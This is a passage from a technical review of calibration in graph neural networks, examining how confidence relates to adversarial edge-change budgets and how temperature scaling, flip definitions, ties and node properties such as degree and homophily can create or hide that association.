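Huang and colleagues confirmed on four citation networks that reducing $\lambda$ in the final layer alone makes GCNs less under-confident and better calibrated. Changing it in every layer improved calibration less and reduced accuracy. They claim only that weight decay contributes to under-confidence, and the experiment supports this. It does not explain why GNNs differ from image classifiers, which are also commonly trained with weight decay but still become over-confident.

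Whether a GNN is under-confident depends on how it was trained as well as on its design. Liu and colleagues found that the accuracy of a four-layer GCN on Cora levelled off at around 150 passes through the data, when the model was still under-confident. Between 200 and 300 passes, it became over-confident. By 400, its ECE had risen to 7.8%, with almost no change in accuracy. A slightly stronger weight decay (0.00075 instead of 0.0005) kept the ECE stable after it reached its lowest value. Researchers often stop training once performance on held-out nodes no longer improves, so they may stop while the model is still under-confident.

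### When the data change

Under-confidence can also turn into over-confidence when the test data differ from the training data. Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, derived a formula for a simplified GNN with two classes, which averages the features of a node's neighbours and applies a linear classifier. If the model is calibrated on the original graph, a prediction with score gap $t$ has confidence $1/(1+e^{-t})$. On a new graph, its accuracy is $1/(1+e^{-\kappa t})$, where

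$$\kappa=\frac{(2h'-1)\,\big(1+4h(1-h)\rho\big)}{(2h-1)\,\big(1+4h'(1-h')\rho\big)}$$

Here $h$ and $h'$ are the homophily of the old and new graphs (the share of edges that join nodes of the same class), and $\rho$ is the strength of the class signal in the features relative to the noise. The model is over-confident if $\kappa < 1$ and under-confident if $\kappa > 1$.

For example, let $h=0.8$ and $\rho=1$, and take a prediction with a gap of 2 and a confidence of 0.88. At homophily 0.9, $\kappa$ is 1.61 and the accuracy of such predictions is 0.96. At homophily 0.6, $\kappa$ is 0.28 and the accuracy is 0.64. Adding noise to the features always lowers $\kappa$ in this model. If the noise variance doubles while homophily stays at 0.8, the accuracy falls to 0.78.

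Bahi then added feature noise to five real graphs. Mean confidence went from 0.07 below accuracy to 0.57 above it on Roman-empire, and from 0.07 above to 0.29 above on Minesweeper. Bahi writes that the gap never changes sign, but the Roman-empire figures contradict this. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its classifier was a logistic regression on averaged neighbour features, not a GCN. But GCNs showed a similar pattern when Stadler and colleagues replaced the features of some CoraML nodes with random noise. Accuracy collapsed, while the models' epistemic scores suggested more certainty.

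ECE can also fall on changed data when the model becomes less accurate. When Huang and colleagues randomly rewired the edges of Cora, the ECE of an uncalibrated GCN fell from 13.5% to 7.2%. They attribute the fall to a severe drop in accuracy, which brought accuracy closer to the model's low confidence. A study of the three claims should therefore measure calibration on the same graph as the budgets, and report accuracy and mean confidence alongside the ECE.

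### One temperature for all nodes

If the model is under-confident on every node, a test of claim 2 on its raw output mostly measures how this bias varies between robustness bins. Temperature scaling, with $T$ chosen to maximize the likelihood of held-out nodes' true classes, removes much of the bias. For an under-confident GNN, $T$ is below 1. At $T=0.5$, the confidence of node 352 in Cora would rise from 0.86 to 0.99.

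As with any shared rescaling, the budgets and the order of the logit margins stay the same, but confidences can change places if there are more than two classes. Suppose that the predicted class of node C leads one rival by 1 and the other by a very large amount, while that of node D leads both rivals by 1.3. At $T=1$, their confidences are

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1}}=0.73\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{1+2e^{-1.3}}=0.65$$

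At $T=0.25$ every lead is four times as large, and the confidences are 0.982 and 0.989. Node D, which has the larger logit margin, is now ahead. (Bahi states that a single temperature cannot change the ranking of nodes by confidence, but this is true only for two classes.)

The direction of this change is not an accident. As $T$ falls, the nearest rival increasingly determines the confidence, so the ranking by confidence approaches the ranking by logit margin. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) has an example with three images and four classes, to which the last row of this table adds a lower temperature:

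| Temperature | Image A | Image B | Image C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.328 | 0.296 | 0.299 | A, C, B |
| 1.0 | 0.450 | 0.400 | 0.380 | A, B, C |
| 0.3 | 0.594 | 0.771 | 0.575 | B, A, C |
| 0.1 | 0.765 | 0.997 | 0.896 | B, C, A |

The logit margins at $T=1$ are 0.12 for A, 0.69 for B and 0.24 for C, so only the last row matches their order. Recalibrating an under-confident GNN could therefore strengthen the correlation between budget and confidence if budgets follow the logit margin more closely than raw confidence.

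Researchers disagree about how often temperature scaling changes the order of inputs ranked by confidence. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* argues that it can usefully reorder only a vanishingly small subset of inputs, because two inputs swap places only at a temperature where their confidences are equal. But that temperature can be anywhere between 1 and the fitted value, so a swap doesn't require an unlikely coincidence. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) warns that rescaling can easily change the order of two inputs, and that no scale between the extremes is the natural one. For a given GNN, the rank correlation between the confidences before and after scaling measures how much the order changes.

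Recalibration also affects some tests of claim 3. Label disagreement between runs stays the same, but differences in probability can grow or shrink. In a two-class problem, suppose the gap between the two class scores is 0.5 in one run and 1.5 in another. The runs' probabilities then differ by 0.20 at $T=1$, by 0.22 at $T=0.5$ and by 0.12 at $T=0.25$. Part of an apparent difference in stability between robust and fragile nodes may therefore come from the scale of the scores.

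### A different temperature for each node

A single temperature cannot correct a model that is over-confident on some nodes and under-confident on others. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed CaGCN, which uses a second GCN to compute a temperature for each node from the model's class scores. Hsu and colleagues proposed GATS, which bases each node's temperature on its class scores, its confidence relative to its neighbours, its similarity to them and its distance from the training nodes.

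Huang and colleagues compared these methods with a shared temperature and with their own method, SCAR. SCAR lowers the weight decay in the final layer and then moves each test node's internal vector slightly towards its predicted class. The table gives the ECE in percent for GCNs trained with 20 labels per class.

| Method | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | CoraFull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 13.47 | 12.48 | 5.86 | 19.86 |
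| One temperature | 4.88 | 6.41 | 5.41 | 10.31 |
| CaGCN | 4.01 | 5.95 | 4.05 | 7.76 |
| GATS | 3.96 | 7.26 | 4.01 | 7.39 |
| SCAR | 3.35 | 3.43 | 3.81 | 6.96 |

A single temperature achieves most of the improvement on Cora but has almost no effect on PubMed, so most of the error on PubMed cannot come from overall scale. GATS did worse than a single temperature on CiteSeer, although Hsu and colleagues found it better in their own experiments, which used 15% of the nodes as labelled data. The best correction seems to depend on the set-up.

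Node-specific temperatures have a serious drawback for testing the link with robustness, because they can reorder the logit margins as well as the confidences. If two nodes have margins of 2 and 1.5 and receive temperatures of 2 and 0.5, their margins become 1 and 3. The budgets don't change, even if the calibrator computes a new temperature on the altered graph. So the correlation between budget and confidence can rise or fall without any change in the GNN's robustness.

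The calibrator may even create the correlation between confidence and robustness. Suppose it gives lower temperatures to nodes that resemble their neighbours, and their predictions also need more edge changes to flip. Confidence will then rise with this budget after recalibration, even if the two were unrelated before. The correlation would be real for the GNN and calibrator together, and useful to someone who deploys both, but it would not show that the GNN's own confidence rises with its robustness.

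SCAR, by contrast, changes how the GNN learns, so the researcher has to measure the budgets again on the new model. On CoraFull, accuracy rose from 62.0% to 64.2% with SCAR, so some predictions must have changed.

The safest procedure is to fit one temperature on nodes outside both the training and test sets, and to report the results for claims 1 and 2 before and after applying it. The raw results describe the confidence users would see, while the rescaled results show whether fragile and robust nodes still differ in calibration once the overall scale is right. If claim 2 holds only before rescaling, the difference came from a bias that a single temperature can correct. Node-specific temperatures belong in a separate analysis that also reports the uncorrected model's logit margins.

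## The published test on graphs, re-examined

Zhang and colleagues used the budgets from MiBTack to repeat the binned image test on a graph. Across ten equal groups of nodes, a GCN's accuracy and mean confidence both rose with the minimum budget. The GCN was over-confident in the groups that were easiest to flip and consistently under-confident in the others. Zhang and colleagues suggested that GNNs may have a "turning point" between over-confidence and under-confidence.

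Taken at face value, the result supports claim 1 (confidence rises with the budget). It supports claim 2 (calibration improves with the budget) only up to the turning point, after which the model is miscalibrated in the other direction. It is not evidence for or against claim 3, because Zhang and colleagues did not compare training runs in this analysis.

However, the same pattern can appear in a GCN whose confidence is unrelated to how many edges it takes to flip a correct prediction. The main reason is that MiBTack defines a flip as leaving the true class, so the ranking depends on whether the original prediction was right. Ties in the budgets make the result even harder to interpret.

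Zhang and colleagues discuss the test in a single paragraph with a figure. They report no correlation coefficient or standard errors, and they don't explain how they ordered nodes with equal budgets or what budget they gave to misclassified nodes. In that paragraph, they also don't name the graph or give the number of nodes. They link to the datasets and to code for the GNNs, but there seems to be no public code for MiBTack that would settle these questions.

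### Most of the ranking is a tie

The analysis probably used the 250 test nodes that Zhang and colleagues attacked in their other experiments. If so, the total number of edge changes puts a limit on how finely the nodes can be ranked. Suppose that every node counts as needing at least one change, and that $n$ of the 250 need exactly one. The others need at least two each, so the total is at least

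$$n+2(250-n)=500-n$$

On Cora the total was 330, so $n$ must be at least 170. The same calculation for all four graphs gives:

| Graph | Total changes | Mean per node | Nodes tied at one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 330 | 1.32 | at least 170 |
| PubMed | 348 | 1.39 | at least 152 |
| CiteSeer | 444 | 1.78 | at least 56 |
| Polblogs | 1,961 | 7.84 | no minimum implied |

Ten equal groups would have 25 nodes each. On Cora, the 170 tied nodes would fill the first six groups and most of the seventh, so at least six of the nine borders between groups would fall between nodes with the same budget. Each of the other three would separate nodes with different budgets only if the budget changed at exactly that place in the ranking.

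If the order within the tie is arbitrary, the first six groups are random samples of the tied nodes, so their accuracy and confidence should differ only by chance. A steady rise across these groups would need another explanation, such as a tie-breaking rule related to confidence.

Chance alone would produce large differences in accuracy between groups this small. The standard error of a group's accuracy is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/25}$, which is 8 percentage points for a true accuracy of 0.8 and 10 points for 0.5. If six groups all had a true accuracy of 0.74, the highest and lowest measured accuracies would still differ by about 22 points on average.

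Zhang and colleagues may have ranked more than the 250 nodes. Their split of Cora leaves 1,988 nodes without labels, and ranking all of them would put about 199 in each group and reduce the standard error to about 3 points. The ties would remain, because the 250 targets were a random sample of test nodes, so roughly two thirds of the full test set should also need only one change. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Efficient Partial Graph Adversarial Attack*, attacked nodes one at a time with a different method and likewise found that most need only a few added edges.

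Polblogs is the exception. Its nodes average about 27 edges and need almost eight changes each, so a ranking there could be much finer.

### How the definition of a flip creates a turning point

Suppose a model gives every node a confidence of 0.8 and classifies 80% of them correctly, so it is perfectly calibrated. Under the true-class definition, the misclassified nodes have a budget of zero and therefore fill the two lowest of the ten groups. Accuracy in these groups is 0 and confidence is 0.8, so the model looks over-confident by 0.8. The other eight groups contain only correct predictions, so their accuracy is 1 and the model looks under-confident by 0.2.

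A turning point therefore appears between the second and third groups, even though every node has the same confidence and the model has no calibration error. Randomly shuffling the budgets of the correctly classified nodes would not change this result.

Almost any other model would show the same pattern. A model can never look over-confident in a group of only correct predictions, because accuracy there is 1 and confidence cannot exceed 1. It always looks over-confident in a group of only errors, where accuracy is 0. For example, a model with a confidence of 0.99 everywhere and an accuracy of 80% is badly over-confident, but it would look under-confident by 0.01 in eight of the ten groups.

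For this reason, the under-confidence in the upper groups does not independently support Wang and colleagues' finding that GNNs are generally under-confident, although Zhang and colleagues remarked that the two findings fit together well.

The definition could also explain why the graph result differs from the image result. Qin and colleagues used the predicted class and found over-confidence in all ten groups. Under the true-class definition, the roughly 860 errors of their CIFAR-10 network would all have had a margin of zero. They would have fallen into the lowest group of 1,000, giving it an accuracy of 0.14. The other nine groups would have had an accuracy of 1, so the same over-confident network would have appeared to have a turning point.

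Statisticians know a similar problem from weather and economic forecasting. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that if people evaluate forecasts only after an extreme event, always predicting a calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) extends the point to any evaluation that separates forecasts by outcome. For example, if a forecaster announces an 80% chance of rain every day and it rains on 80% of days, the forecasts look much too high on the dry days and too low on the wet ones. The 2023 paper recommends grouping forecasts by what they predicted and averaging the outcomes in each group.

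Ranking nodes by the true-class budget separates them partly by outcome, whereas a ranking by the predicted-class budget does not use the true labels.

### Why ties would hide the problem

If Zhang and colleagues had recorded a budget of zero for every misclassified node, the lowest group would probably have had an accuracy of 0, which would have been easy to notice. But MiBTack may well record a budget of one instead. The search starts with a budget of one edge and stops as soon as it finds a successful attack that uses one edge or fewer. If a node is already misclassified, the first edge change will usually count as a success, because MiBTack picks changes that move the node further from its true class.

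The misclassified nodes would then share a budget of one with the many correctly classified nodes that one edge can flip. In an invented example with 250 nodes, the model classifies 205 correctly. That is 82%, the accuracy Zhu and colleagues report for a GCN on a slightly larger version of Cora. Its mean confidence is 0.85 on the correct predictions and 0.62 on the 45 errors. Among the correct predictions, budget and confidence are unrelated. If each error has a budget of one, 170 nodes tie at that value, and their order is random. The table gives the expected values.

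| Budget recorded for errors | Groups | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.62 | +0.62 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.67 | +0.47 |
| 0 | 3 to 10 | 1.00 | 0.85 | −0.15 |
| 1 | 1 to 6 | 0.74 | 0.79 | +0.05 |
| 1 | 7 | 0.79 | 0.80 | +0.01 |
| 1 | 8 to 10 | 1.00 | 0.85 | −0.15 |

With either rule, accuracy rises, confidence rises, and the model goes from over-confident to under-confident, as Zhang and colleagues observed. When errors count as one change, the numbers also look realistic, with mild over-confidence at the bottom and moderate under-confidence at the top. Confidence rises because models are usually less confident when they are wrong, and the errors are all in the lower groups.

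Ties also make the turning point less certain to appear. If every confidence in the example were 0.10 lower, counting errors as one change would make the model look under-confident by about 0.05 in the first six groups, with no turning point. Counting them as zero would still make the two lowest groups look heavily over-confident. So if MiBTack did record errors as one change, the published over-confidence in the lowest groups depends partly on how confident the GCN was, not only on the definition. That result still doesn't show that fragility and over-confidence go together, because errors fall in the lower groups whether or not their predicted class would be easy to change.

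### What remains of the findings

The definition would lead us to expect both the rise in accuracy and the turning point, so they are not evidence of a link between robustness and calibration. They could still have another cause. Misclassified nodes may often lie close to a decision boundary, where a few edge changes would move them to another class, right or wrong. The lower groups would then contain many errors under the predicted-class definition too. The published analysis cannot distinguish this from the effect of the definition.

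The rise in confidence is more informative, because neither definition uses confidence to form the groups. But part of the rise comes from putting the errors at the bottom. In the example, this accounts for a rise of 0.06, from 0.79 to 0.85. A much larger rise would suggest that confidence also increases with the budget among correct predictions. Repeating the analysis on those predictions alone would be the simplest way to check.

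Zhu and colleagues made a comparison of this kind while looking for nodes that are easy to attack. They attacked a whole graph at once and considered only the nodes that a GCN had classified correctly before the attack. They then tried to predict which of these nodes would flip from five properties: degree, two measures of centrality, the clustering coefficient (how densely a node's neighbours are connected to each other), and the gap between the model's two highest outputs. In most cases, the output gap and degree were the best predictors, and together they predicted the outcome better than other pairs. With a second attack, the nodes that kept their class tended to have larger gaps and higher degrees.

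Because this comparison leaves out the misclassified nodes, it avoids the problem with the true-class definition. It is the best available evidence for a form of claim 1 on graphs, but it has two weaknesses:

- **A shared budget:** the attack has a fixed number of edge changes for the whole graph, so a node may keep its class only because the attack spent its changes elsewhere. The result records whether each node flipped, not how many changes it needed.
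- **A preference for small gaps:** some attacks choose edges with a loss based on the hyperbolic tangent of the output gap, as the attack that Zhu and colleagues propose does. The slope of this function is 1 at a gap of zero but only 0.07 at a gap of 2, so the attack gains most from nodes that are already close to a tie. If the attacks in the comparison used such a loss, they would have flipped more nodes with small gaps partly because they aimed at them.

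No later study appears to have repeated the binned test on graphs. *The Confidence Trap* (2026), which is about attacks on GNN calibration, calls the robustness of calibrated GNNs to changes in the graph "largely unexplored".

### A rerun that would settle it

The most useful rerun would compute two budgets for every test node of the same trained GCN, one for leaving the true class and one for leaving the predicted class. The two are equal for correct predictions, so any difference between the curves would come from misclassified nodes. If the turning point disappeared with the predicted-class budget, the true-class definition had created it. If it remained across several training runs, Zhang and colleagues would have found a real property of GCNs.

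This comparison should exclude training nodes. Zügner and Günnemann found that labelled nodes were on average more robust to feature changes than unlabelled ones. A GCN also usually classifies its training nodes correctly and with high confidence, so including them could produce an association between robustness and confidence that does not hold for new predictions.

On Cora, comparing nodes that need one change with nodes that need more makes more sense than forming ten equal groups. This comparison doesn't require an attack, because a brute-force check of all 1,988 test nodes takes only about 4.9 million classifications. Testing all of them instead of 250 also reduces the standard error of the difference in accuracy between the two groups from about 5 points to about 2, if about two thirds of the nodes need one change and accuracy is around 0.8.

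Polblogs would be the better graph for testing whether confidence keeps rising over a wide range of budgets. The mean budget on Polblogs was 7.8 changes for a GCN, 13.3 for SGC and 22.0 for APPNP. Polblogs also has only two classes, so confidence and the logit margin would give the same ranking.

The location of a turning point means little by itself, because it depends on the scale of the class scores. Suppose that confidence is 0.05 above accuracy on fragile nodes and 0.15 below it on robust ones. If a lower temperature raised both confidences by 0.15, the robust nodes would be well calibrated, the fragile ones would be over-confident by 0.20, and the turning point would disappear. Confidence minus accuracy would still differ by 0.20 between the two groups. The rerun should therefore report this difference before and after temperature scaling, with an interval that reflects the variation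 between nodes and between training runs.

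## Properties of nodes that create or hide an association

Even a rerun with predicted-class budgets could find an association that comes from some other property of the nodes. For example, if well-connected nodes are both harder to flip and more confidently classified, confidence will rise with the budget across the graph, even if it doesn't among nodes with the same number of edges. Such a property is called a confound, and the usual remedy is to compare nodes with the same value of it.

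Holding a node property fixed can also remove a real link between confidence and the minimum budget. Neither affects the other directly, but both depend on the gap between the class scores. A property that changes both by changing this gap is part of the mechanism, so holding it fixed removes what the researcher wants to measure. A property is a confound if it affects the budget or the confidence in some other way, for example by changing how much a single edge can move the gap. Some properties are both part of the mechanism and confounds.

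### Degree

Zhang and colleagues plotted budget against degree for the target nodes in Cora and CiteSeer, and fitted a straight line for each dataset. Both lines sloped upwards, so nodes with more edges tended to need more changes. But many nodes lay below the line and flipped after fewer changes than half the number of their neighbours.

As in the earlier averaging example, a larger neighbourhood can raise the budget without changing confidence, so the association depends on whether well-connected nodes also have larger score gaps. Here are two invented graphs with four nodes each:

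| Degree | Budget | Confidence in graph 1 | Confidence in graph 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

In graph 1, confidence rises with the budget overall but not among nodes of equal degree, so degree has created the association. In graph 2, confidence rises with the budget among nodes of equal degree but falls overall, so degree has hidden the association. Comparing nodes of similar degree reveals both effects. The overall result still matters, because a high degree can also enlarge the score gap in a GCN, which makes degree partly a mechanism for the association.

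Degree can affect calibration too. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhance GNNs with Reliable Confidence Estimation via Adversarial Calibration Learning*, trained a GCN on PubMed and looked separately at the quarter of nodes with the most edges. The GCN was under-confident on the whole graph, but over-confident on the high-degree nodes when its confidence was high. Every correction they tried raised confidence in both groups, which improved calibration overall but worsened it for the high-degree nodes. On Cora, they saw a similar failure in one class, so the affected group varies between graphs.

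If the high-degree nodes in PubMed also have the largest budgets, over-confidence would appear among the most robust nodes, which is the opposite of the pattern that Zhang and colleagues reported. Temperature scaling would make this over-confidence stronger, so a test that reports calibration before and after scaling should do so separately for different ranges of degree.

### Neighbours that agree

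The neighbours' classes matter as well as their number. Hsu and colleagues measured how far a node's predicted class agrees with those of its neighbours:

$$\ln\frac{n_a+1}{n_d+1}$$

where $n_a$ neighbours have the same predicted class as the node and $n_d$ have a different one. They trained GCNs and GATs on seven graphs (Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed, two Amazon product networks and two co-author networks) and found that calibration error tends to be much lower for nodes with strongly agreeing neighbours.

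This measure depends on degree as well as agreement. If all neighbours agree, a node with one neighbour scores $\ln 2 = 0.69$, while a node with 30 scores $\ln 31 = 3.43$.

The way Hsu and colleagues assigned a calibration error to each node is a more serious limitation. They sorted the nodes into bins by confidence and gave every node the error of its bin, so two nodes in the same bin have the same error regardless of their neighbours. Suppose a bin has a mean confidence of 0.70. Half its nodes have mixed neighbours and are right 60% of the time, and the other half have agreeing neighbours and are right 90% of the time. The bin's accuracy is 0.75, so every node gets an error of 0.05, although the model is over-confident by 0.10 on the first half and under-confident by 0.20 on the second.

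The finding means that nodes with agreeing neighbours usually have confidences in a range where the model is well calibrated. It doesn't show that agreement makes a given confidence more trustworthy. Testing that requires computing accuracy separately for nodes with different levels of agreement.

There is a theoretical reason to expect a difference. Tae, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *HoTS*, analysed a random graph in which each node's features equal its class's mean plus Gaussian noise. A single linear GCN layer averages the features of a node and its $d$ neighbours. This divides the noise variance $\sigma^2$ by $d+1$, and it multiplies the class signal by $(1+d\tilde h)/(d+1)$, where

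$$\tilde h=\frac{Kh-1}{K-1}$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes and $h$ is the share of neighbours that have the node's true class. The value of $\tilde h$ is 1 if all neighbours share the node's class and 0 if they do so no more often than chance. Let $s$ contain the scores for how well the averaged features match each class. The true class probabilities are then

$$P(y=c)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\rho_0\,(1+d\tilde h)}{\sigma^2}\,s\right)_c$$

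where $\rho_0$ is the distance from each class mean to their common centre. The factor in front of $s$ acts like one over a temperature, so the right temperature depends on the neighbours. For example, take two classes, four neighbours and $\rho_0/\sigma^2=0.5$, and let class A lead by 1:

| Share of neighbours in the node's class | Factor | True probability of class A |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
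| 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.38 |

A model that applies the softmax directly to these scores gives A a probability of 0.73 in every row. It is under-confident in the first two rows and over-confident in the others.

If nodes with agreeing neighbours also need more edge changes to flip, the model would be over-confident on fragile nodes and under-confident on robust ones. The pattern Zhang and colleagues found may therefore be real, although their definition of a flip could also have produced it. But the formula assumes a one-layer linear model, equal degrees and known true labels, so it only suggests what a trained GCN might do.

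The experimental support for this theory is indirect. Tae and colleagues built a calibrator from it, which had the lowest mean ECE (4.79%) of the methods they compared on 18 benchmarks. But the calibrator sets each node's temperature from both estimated homophily and the entropy of the prediction, so its advantage over a single temperature can't be attributed to homophily alone.

Whether to adjust for agreement depends on the claim. For claim 1, agreement is mainly a mechanism, because agreeing neighbours enlarge the score gap, which raises both confidence and budget. Suppose all nodes with agreeing neighbours have a confidence of 0.95 and a budget of five, and all others have a confidence of 0.60 and a budget of one. Comparing only nodes with equal agreement would show no association, even though confidence identifies the fragile nodes perfectly. The main result for claim 1 should therefore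 be reported without adjusting for agreement.

For claim 2, it is also useful to run an adjusted analysis, which shows whether the budget helps to predict miscalibration once agreement is known. Agreement takes almost no computation, so if the budget adds nothing, there is no need to attack every node. The adjustment should use predicted classes rather than true labels. A misclassified node usually has few neighbours of its true class, so adjusting for true-label homophily would partly adjust for whether the prediction was right.

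### Distance from the labelled nodes

Hsu and colleagues also found lower calibration errors at training nodes and their direct neighbours than at nodes farther away. Huang and colleagues offer a partial explanation. In a simplified GNN with $K$ layers, the training nodes of a class have no influence on nodes of that class more than $K$ steps away. Huang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the distance between a node's internal vector and the weight vector of its class, and this limit rises as the influence weakens. A larger distance would tend to lower the node's confidence, but the upper limit does not prove that remote nodes actually have lower confidence.

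There is less evidence about budgets. Zügner and Günnemann found that labelled nodes are more robust to feature changes, but this may not extend to edge changes or to the neighbours of labelled nodes. If it extends to both, nodes near the training set would have larger budgets and better calibration, which would support claim 2 even if the budget played no direct role.

A node's distance to the nearest labelled node is also related to its degree. If a random tenth of the nodes have labels, a node with one edge has a 10% chance of having a labelled neighbour, while a node with ten edges has about a 65% chance. An apparent effect of distance may therefore be an effect of degree. A study can control for both by excluding the training nodes and comparing test nodes at the same distance and with similar degrees.

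### Confidence relative to the neighbours

Hsu and colleagues also studied a node's confidence minus the mean confidence of its neighbours. Nodes less confident than their neighbours tended to be worse calibrated.

The difference between a node's confidence and the mean confidence of its neighbours is a poor control because it contains the node's own confidence. If two nodes are both 0.10 below a neighbour mean of 0.80, they both have a confidence of 0.70, which leaves no difference in confidence to compare with their budgets.

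This factor also seems to matter little in practice. Hsu and colleagues removed it from their calibrator GATS on Cora, CiteSeer and Amazon Photo, and the ECE changed by at most 0.07 percentage points. Removing the special treatment of training nodes and their neighbours raised the ECE by up to 0.53 points. Both effects are smaller than the standard deviations between runs, which were about 0.5 to 1.6 points.

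### When a new edge changes the correct class

A document's citations are part of the evidence about its topic, so changing them may change which class is most likely to be correct. A model that then changes its prediction has responded correctly, but in all of these comparisons a small budget counts as a weakness of the model.

Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, measured how often this happens on synthetic graphs with two classes and 1,000 nodes. They connected each pair of nodes with a probability of 0.63% if the classes matched and 0.15% if they differed, which gives about as many same-class and different-class edges per node as in Cora. Because they knew these probabilities, they could calculate a node's most likely class after any change. The table gives the percentage of nodes whose most likely class changed after gaining edges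 to nodes of the other class.

| Accuracy from features alone | 1 edge | 2 edges | 3 edges | 4 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59.0% | 11.2 | 31.2 | 53.8 | 73.0 |
| 68.4% | 9.1 | 25.7 | 46.8 | 66.6 |
| 83.4% | 4.4 | 14.1 | 28.8 | 47.0 |
| 97.5% | 0.8 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 9.8 |

The nodes have about four edges on average, so a few added edges can outweigh the original neighbours unless the features are very informative. Some studies allow as many changes as the node's degree plus two. With that limit, the most likely class changed for 99.4% of the nodes in the second row.

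Gosch and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of mistake on nodes that the model originally assigns to their most likely class. An adversarial example is a change that alters the prediction but not the most likely class, and an over-robust example is a change that alters the most likely class but not the prediction. When they allowed each node up to as many changes as its degree and used a weak attack, 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness on one set of graphs was over-robustness. With Nettack, the stronger attack of Zügner and colleagues, the share was 11.4%.

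The same edge probabilities show how an ideal classifier would behave. When it knows the labels of all the other nodes, each hostile change (adding an edge to the other class or deleting one within the node's class) lowers the log-odds of the predicted class by

$$\ln\frac{0.0063\times 0.9985}{0.0015\times 0.9937}\approx 1.44$$

A prediction with confidence $\hat c$ starts with log-odds of $\ln\frac{\hat c}{1-\hat c}$, so the minimum budget is

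$$\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{1}{1.44}\,\ln\frac{\hat c}{1-\hat c}\right\rfloor+1$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The budget is two at a confidence of 0.90, three at 0.95 and four at 0.99. Claim 1 therefore holds for the ideal classifier, apart from ties. Claim 2 does not, because its probabilities are correct at every budget. An association between confidence and budget is thus what a good model should show, whereas a difference in calibration between fragile and robust nodes is a departure from the ideal.

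Over-robustness, where a model keeps its prediction long after the evidence has changed, can hide the association. If a GCN is over-robust on low-degree nodes, those with moderate confidence can withstand many changes to the graph. On Cora-ML, a version of Cora, Gosch and colleagues found that the median node with a single edge withstood more than ten added edges. They used a weak attack that connects the target to the most similar nodes of another class, so a stronger attack might flip many of these nodes with far fewer changes.

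On synthetic graphs, one can compare each node's budget under the GNN with its budget under the ideal classifier. A lower budget under the GNN indicates genuine fragility, and a higher one indicates over-robustness. For real graphs the ideal classifier is unknown, so the budget is best described as sensitivity to edge changes.

### Training choices

Differences between nodes from different models can reflect the models' design and training as well as the nodes' own properties. The table combines budgets from Zhang and colleagues with calibration errors from Liu and colleagues, who trained the same three model designs in their study of citation networks.

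| Graph | Model | Mean changes per node | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 1.32 | 23.5% |
| Cora | SGC | 1.54 | 26.0% |
| Cora | APPNP | 2.03 | 14.9% |
| PubMed | GCN | 1.39 | 10.6% |
| PubMed | SGC | 1.46 | 22.4% |
| PubMed | APPNP | 2.11 | 4.4% |

APPNP is the most robust and the best calibrated on both graphs, but SGC is slightly more robust than the GCN and worse calibrated, so these results don't consistently support a general link. The two studies also used different training settings, and the settings differed between designs within a study. Zhang and colleagues gave the GCN 100 times as much weight decay as the other two designs, and gave APPNP 64 hidden units instead of 16.

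Settings such as weight decay, width and depth can change a network's confidence considerably. Weight decay lowers it. Liu and colleagues found that wider networks tend to be better calibrated, with almost no change in accuracy. Depth had a less regular effect in their experiments. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from two layers to three, rose until five or six, and then fell again. Extra layers also make a prediction depend on more distant nodes, which gives an attacker more edges to exploit.

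The control is to calculate the association within one trained model, and then repeat the calculation for other designs and training runs.

### Graphs with many edges

Pooling nodes from several graphs can also create an association. The averages below come from the graph sizes and total budgets that Zhang and colleagues report for a GCN.

| Graph | Mean degree | Mean budget | Budget divided by degree |
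|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | 3.5 | 1.78 | 0.51 |
| Cora | 4.1 | 1.32 | 0.32 |
| PubMed | 4.5 | 1.39 | 0.31 |
| Polblogs | 27.4 | 7.84 | 0.29 |

Polblogs needs about six times as many changes per node as Cora, but it is slightly less robust relative to its mean degree. Zhang and colleagues attribute its large budgets to its many edges, and these ratios support that explanation. But the number of edges may not be the only cause, because Polblogs also has only two classes and no node features.

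Each graph should be analyzed separately, because the number of classes alone would distort a pooled analysis. Confidence cannot fall below 0.50 on Polblogs, which has two classes, but can fall to 0.14 on Cora, which has seven. Polblogs nodes would therefore tend to have both higher budgets and higher confidence than Cora nodes, even if budget and confidence were unrelated within each graph.

Graph density, the share of all possible edges that exist, is a poor substitute for mean degree here. PubMed is less dense than Cora because it has many more nodes, but its nodes have slightly more edges on average. Liu and colleagues studied density by deleting random edges and retesting calibration. GAT remained better calibrated than GCN on Cora and CiteSeer, but the order varied on PubMed. They measured only accuracy and calibration, so the experiment doesn't show whether budgets and confidence change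 together as a graph loses edges.

### Graphs where neighbours usually differ

Most of this evidence comes from graphs in which neighbours tend to share a class. In a heterophilic graph, edges mostly join different classes. With two classes, an ideal classifier can use such edges equally well, because a neighbour in one class is evidence for the other. If we swap the two edge probabilities in the synthetic graphs above, each hostile change still lowers the log-odds by 1.44. The attacker now adds edges between the target and nodes of its own class, but the relation between confidence and budget stays the same.

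A GCN may not behave like this, because it mixes the neighbours' features with positive weights. In the analysis by Tae and colleagues, the wrong class scores higher when $\tilde h$ falls below $-1/d$. With two classes and four neighbours, this happens when fewer than 37.5% of the neighbours share the node's class. Temperature scaling cannot correct the error, because dividing the scores by a positive temperature does not change their order.

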